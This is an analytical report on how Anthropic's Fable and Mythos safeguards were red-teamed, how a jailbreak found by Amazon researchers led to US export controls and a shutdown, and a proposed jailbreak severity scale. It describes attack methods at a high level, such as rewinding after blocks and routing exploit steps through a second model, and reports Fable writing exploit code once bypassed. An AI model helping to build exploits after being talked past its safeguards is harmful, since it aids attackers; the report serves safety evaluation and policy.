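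Anthropic also tested the line between looking for flaws in source code, which Fable 5.1 allows, and looking for them in compiled binaries, which it blocks. The examples came from real traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, and a language model graded them. The test was hard enough that Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the forbidden binary work. But the sample excludes any request the monitoring probes missed. If Fable's probe misses the same kinds of request, the test overstates that probe's recall.

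Safeguards can also be tested on whole tasks. In each ExploitBench attempt, the model gets a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. By then, the model could have worked out what mistake the patch corrects and perhaps triggered the flaw.

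The benchmark gives credit only for stages of an attack that the model demonstrates. A clear explanation of the flaw gets no credit, though it might save an expert several hours. The explanation would help a beginner much less, because building the exploit is the hard part.

The average also doesn't show how widely the timing of the flags varied. If every flag came at turn 27, no attempt would get very far. But the average would also be 27 if three quarters of the flags came at turn 3 and the rest at turn 99, and attempts flagged that late could already contain much of an exploit. Anthropic could test for this by giving Fable's unfinished attempts to Opus 4.8. If Opus then completes more exploits than it does from scratch, the flags come too late.

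The three unflagged attempts are about 0.7% of the total. Anthropic did not report whether any of them produced an exploit, and the model may have given up. If the safeguards missed attempts at random at this rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one going unflagged, but would also leave roughly 99 flagged attempts in the account's records.

### How much legitimate work they interrupt

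To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than the safeguards on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 did slightly better on flaw-finding in source code than Opus 5 had at its launch, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

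Real sessions are a much better guide to everyday interruptions than the exam questions the independent tester used in June. However, people may give Fable longer jobs than they gave the older Opus models, and so run into more mistaken flags. The grader may also make mistakes. Like the classifier, it was a language model applying Anthropic's policy, so the two may misjudge the same sessions. Security professionals could check a few hundred of the grader's decisions by hand.

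### Attacks on Fable 5.1

For the September release, Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get past the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task and found no universal jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one consisted of finding and repairing a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, Fable gave help that the policy also allows, such as fixes and explanations. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but a less capable second model supplied the decisive attack steps.

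Whether those four sessions matter depends on what the second model could have done by itself. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without Fable's help, which would mean Fable added little. Anthropic could test this by giving the second model the same four tasks alone. Without that comparison, the sessions are compatible with either no uplift or a modest amount.

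10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, independently created tasks and ran an automated attacker on them. In 24 scenarios built around a file with a known flaw, the attacker sometimes got Fable to identify and demonstrate the flaw, which the policy permits, but never got it to produce a working exploit. In a separate set of 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, the attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use.

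Anthropic also has an automated attacker, a helpful-only model that acts as a human tester. It can call Fable up to 400 times per session. When a classifier blocks the attacker, it is notified and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. The tasks include ransomware, data theft and exploiting known flaws, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal.

In June, this attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. It also completed most of them with Opus 4.6, which has no blocking cyber safeguards. This control shows that the tasks were possible and that Fable 5's low completion rate came from its safeguards.

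The 57% for Opus 4.8 also matters because that model answers the cyber requests Fable blocks. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and a criminal who wanted only that could have gone straight to Opus. Fable's stronger safeguards matter for harder work that Opus can't do. The automated test is good evidence that those safeguards are difficult to get past, but it doesn't measure how much harm they prevent.

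For the September test, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, improved its checks for cheating and ran every model eight times. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks changed, the June percentages aren't directly comparable with the September results. The limit of 400 calls also makes the test easier for Fable than a real campaign would be, although an attacker who continued much longer would leave more evidence.

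### The launch tests in June

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic gave several groups a set of attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. A failure was therefore more likely to be due to the safeguards than to a lack of ability. The table shows four of the larger efforts.

| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
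| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | Five days adapting one attack, and about five on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

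A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The public bug bounty is the largest test by number of attempts, but Anthropic estimated that the attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each. Ten people working full time could put in that many hours in two and a half weeks, which is within reach of an organised criminal group.

Participants also worked under limits a real attacker might not face. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't rewind the conversation after a block. Both successes were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

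The public contestants attacked a modified Opus 4.8, not Fable itself. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier but needed its own probe, because a probe reads one particular model's activations, and Fable's probe may be better or worse. Anthropic's launch announcement reported no successful jailbreak so far on complex, realistic tasks in its "production system". Trajectory Labs had exploited a Firefox flaw, but with the modified Opus 4.8. Both reports can be accurate, yet someone who read only the announcement could think that nobody had managed anything so serious against safeguards of this kind.

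Specialists at the AI Security Institute had more freedom than the bounty contestants and chose their own methods. Within a few hours they developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete one. The institute called these findings interim, and its testing was still under way when Fable launched. It also warned that the time it needed doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during a shortened testing period.

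Another partner, which Anthropic did not name, got a very different result. It tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers recognised old attacks better than new ones, since a developer can train them on published jailbreaks but not on ones that have yet to be invented. The institute's work is therefore better evidence of how well the restrictions work against skilled attackers, while the 30 failed jailbreaks are reassuring about people who copy prompts from the internet.

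Two smaller efforts also failed to complete the tasks. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to produce ransomware. The other effort, by the company ALICE, found that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently.

### Biology, vetted accounts and other developers

Nearly all of these attacks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's June and September system cards each have a section on attempts to get past the cyber safeguards, but neither has one for the broad biology classifiers. The 2025 research prototype covered only chemical weapons, so its jailbreak results don't transfer to restrictions on most advanced biology.

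Some tests use a simulated user who gradually steers the model towards a harmful goal. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) or production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 handled conversations about biological weapons worse than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found that the Claude app's system prompt and the production safeguards each helped close the gap. But internal experts had written the simulated user's aims and tactics in advance, so this was a milder test than an attack by a specialist free to choose their own.

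The biology restriction is also harder to test than the cybersecurity one. A program can confirm within seconds that an exploit works, but nobody can safely make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether Fable's instructions were right. Expert reviewers have to judge the text instead, and they may disagree about whether a partial answer would help an attacker.

A vetted account needs its own tests. On the bank tester's Mythos account, the biology classifiers have to work while some or all of the cyber classifiers are off. The outside attack tests for the two releases targeted Fable or the modified Opus 4.8, which had either both kinds of protection or only the cyber kind. To find out whether lifting restrictions in one domain weakens those in another, testers would have to attack the biology restriction on an account with cyber approval and compare the result with Fable's.

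Results that combine many subjects are of limited help in testing whether a particular restriction holds. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An average across all ten could look good even if the safeguards in one category failed badly, so a reader interested in biology needs the biology figure.

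Comparing developers is harder still. The AI Security Institute said its Fable results were not directly comparable to its tests of other models' safeguards. A fair comparison between Fable and one of OpenAI's restricted models would need equally skilled attackers, equal time, and tasks that both companies forbid. Otherwise, a model could appear more secure just because its testers had less time.

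### How much a failed attack proves

A test that finds no jailbreak can at best put an upper limit on the success rate. If the 2,000 private submissions were independent and equally likely to succeed, and none did, a standard statistical rule puts the chance of success per attempt below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. But at a 0.15% chance per attempt, an attacker would still expect three successes in another 2,000 attempts. One universal jailbreak may be enough, because the attacker can keep using it.

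Real attempts also differ from one another, so even this limit is unreliable. Two days of work by a specialist may reveal more than thousands of casual prompts. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, which is less than two weeks of full-time work for one person, while a state or a criminal group could assign several people for months.

The developer also has considerable control over the tests. Anthropic chose most of the tasks, paid many of the testers and decided which of Trajectory Labs' 11 reports counted as breaks. This doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic did publish findings that were unwelcome shortly before a launch. But the result can depend on how a break is defined. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI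 Jailbreak*. Independent judges who see the full transcripts could settle such disputes more convincingly than either side.

Outside reviewers usually have less to work with. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's documentation was, comparing it with earlier cards and with those from OpenAI and Google. Because it did not evaluate the models directly, this kind of review can reveal a missing method or a vague claim but not a failing classifier.

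Test results also go out of date when the classifiers change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, so the June tests covered a system the public used only briefly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the new classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted US export controls. This is good evidence about one known technique, but to learn whether the change opened a gap elsewhere, Anthropic would have to repeat the earlier attacks and let testers look for new ones.

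In June, Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak take enough time and resources that it could intervene before anyone used it at scale. That plan depends on noticing the attacker in time, so a realistic test would also hide from Anthropic's reviewers which accounts belong to testers and record how long the reviewers take to spot them.

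## Responding when a restriction is bypassed

Anthropic expected people to bypass some of Fable's restrictions, and planned to retrain the classifiers and block attackers as it found them. But the first bypass to alarm the US government led to export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government imposed them on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, because of a reported fault in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then cut off all customers' access to both models.

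### From the launch to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud platform. Soon after the launch on 9 June, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon took its report to the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without details.

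Both models were still online at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter's central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. US export law counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

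The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The government's reasons

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out, so the public record consists of leaked letters and officials' remarks. The Commerce Department saw a risk that someone would divert the models to foreign military intelligence, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

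The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the shutdown would not have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

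The Executive Brief also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That would be a much stronger reason than the Amazon report alone, because an adversary would be exploiting the fault. But Semafor did not name its sources, and it was unclear what evidence they had.

Acting first was defensible, because officials couldn't quickly tell how far the technique reached, and a company can restore access later but can't undo an attack. But restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address this danger. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while a British hospital lost Fable even for drafting letters. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

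The order's legal basis was also odd. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals in general, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

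### The same flaws from weaker models

Anthropic complied but disputed the finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

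Over the next two weeks, Anthropic ran its fuller comparison. Opus 4.8 and other weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unblocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she thought the technique was simple and that attackers could also use it to find flaws. But she thought defenders needed exactly this help, and that any attempt to remove it would only weaken the model for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and building exploits.

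Anthropic's published tests support the signatories on finding flaws, where the scores are close, but not on building exploits, where Mythos 5 completed ten times as many for Firefox as Opus 4.8. This difference made the exact content of Amazon's report important. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on Fable writing "proofs of concept", small programs that show a flaw is real. Defenders use such programs to understand and repair flaws, but an attacker can sometimes develop one into a working attack.

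The comparison covered only the flaws in the report, and the same technique might have led Fable to other flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic could have tested this by using the technique on unfamiliar code with flaws that only Mythos 5 had found.

Anthropic had also done the comparison itself and chosen Moussouris as the reviewer. She was well qualified, having worked on security at Microsoft and advised the government. But an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a political opponent, and that choosing her may have worsened relations. A reviewer both sides had accepted beforehand would have been harder to dismiss.

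### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

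The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which interrupts programmers more often. Moussouris had predicted something like this, but she had also thought Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the technique, and Anthropic did block it.

Blocking the technique did little to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in Amazon's report, because Fable passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The new classifier is useful mainly if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus can't find. The classifier also gave the government a specific fix to test before lifting the controls.

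Anthropic relaxed the restriction after repairing it. On 1 September, less than three months after the shutdown, it began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. This allowed ordinary users to get much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

### One fault and every use of two configurations

Mythos 5 came back before Fable. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

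Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" the two models presented. Anthropic restored Fable in its own products the next day.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber restrictions before 12 June | On for everyone | Lifted for vetted partners |
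| Reported bypass | Yes, of the cyber restrictions | None; partners already had this help |
| What users lost | Every use, in every domain | Every use, in every domain |
| First users to regain access | The public, on 1 July | Approved US organisations, after 26 June |

The government restored the less restricted configuration first, which makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model. Officials could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public. The list served the same purpose for Mythos as the cyber classifiers do for Fable.

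Taking Mythos away from these organisations in the first place is much harder to justify. A bank's security team did not need a bypass to look for flaws, because Anthropic had already approved it for that work. A physicist or an accountant using Fable was not involved in the dispute. Each lost the strongest model because of a fault in a restriction that didn't apply to the bank and rarely affected the other two.

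Domain restrictions are supposed to let a developer tighten one domain and leave the rest alone. Anthropic could have sent every request with any connection to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. But this would still have depended on recognising such requests, and officials had just learned that Fable's classifiers could fail to do so. The requests the classifiers had missed also looked like ordinary programming, so Anthropic might have had to send nearly all programming requests to Opus to be sure of catching them. Fable would still have been available for other work, such as accounting.

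The controls also applied to the models as a whole. Commerce could have written a licence that exempted uses outside cybersecurity, but it would have had to trust Anthropic's classifiers to enforce the exemption. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests responses that officials could match to the severity of the case. They could ask for a fix for the particular jailbreak or broader changes to the safeguards, limit access to people with verified identities, or cut off the public entirely. In June the government moved from failed talks to the most drastic of these within a day.

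Anthropic's vetting programmes now collect identity documents from individual applicants, so in a similar case it could probably let some of them keep access under a rule based on nationality. It would still have no such documents for most Fable users.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. Earlier testing alone would probably not have prevented the June shutdown, because the government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic and the government had no agreed procedure for handling a jailbreak found after the launch.

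By August the White House had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models, but it did not plan to publish the details. Semafor's *View* reported that officials were asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Keeping the details secret may protect some sensitive tests, but it means customers cannot tell what would lead to another shutdown.

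### The proposed severity scale

The two sides had also lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic called Amazon's finding narrow and minor, while officials called it a threat to national security. More such disputes are likely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

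When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
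|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, on the first or second try | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
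| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the reviewer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Reviewers may not lower that level, but they may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no repair is possible soon or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack CJS-4, and a standard tutorial example of a database attack CJS-0.

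In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the result depends on the date. Suppose a single prompt gets a model to find this flaw in logging software, and only a trusted reporter knows the prompt. In December 2021, no other tool can find the flaw, so capability gain is high. Ease of weaponisation is also high, because one prompt is enough. Breadth is zero because the technique works on only one vulnerability, and discoverability is zero because the reporter has kept the prompt secret.

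The total is therefore moderate, even though the flaw could endanger a huge number of systems. Reviewers could correct this by raising the level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so.

If somebody reported the same prompt today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there. The rating would be the same even if the prompt were widely available online.

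Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. The technique's simplicity would not count. If the technique had helped with even a few flaws that weaker models miss, capability gain would be above zero, and its simplicity would raise the rating. The rating can therefore depend heavily on which flaws and rival models the reviewer chooses for the comparison.

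### Who assigns the rating

At present that reviewer usually works for the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but point out that developers gain by understating severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Anthropic had even more at stake in June, when its best public product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove noted that the possibility of another government shutdown could be a concern during the sale.

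Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, rate them and tell every affected developer. Until one exists, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an outside expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. Outsiders could then see how often a developer overruled the expert, though the conflict of interest would remain.

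CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other models and judge its severity. The government has no product to protect, but it isn't neutral either. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic and the government would both have more reason to accept a rating from a body independent of them.

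CNAS also proposes an axis called depth, which the CJS scale doesn't have. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. This would be a useful addition. In the launch tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and had extended it to some steps of longer tasks within days. The CJS scale captures this difference only indirectly, through how much work the attacker still has to do.

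Resilient Cyber also warns that a jailbreak rating could mislead people in the way that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations repaired flaws in order of their scores, although the basic score ignores whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. Similarly, the same jailbreak technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own use, and Resilient Cyber expects most of them not to bother.

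Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but saw the scale as Anthropic's attempt to write rules for the whole industry. By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

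The forum's framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3, and it also measures capability gain against what is available at the time. It groups the axes into severity and likelihood before combining them. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the result in either direction, which should prevent a trivial jailbreak from earning a high rating just because it is famous. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security practices. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

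Both schemes cover only cybersecurity, and Anthropic also treats reports differently by domain. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, which doesn't pay for these reports. For biological and chemical weapons, a researcher must first be accepted into a bounty programme and sign an agreement that forbids disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown. More secrecy is reasonable in biology, where a published technique could help someone make a weapon before the developer blocks it. But the agreement could allow researchers to warn governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness.
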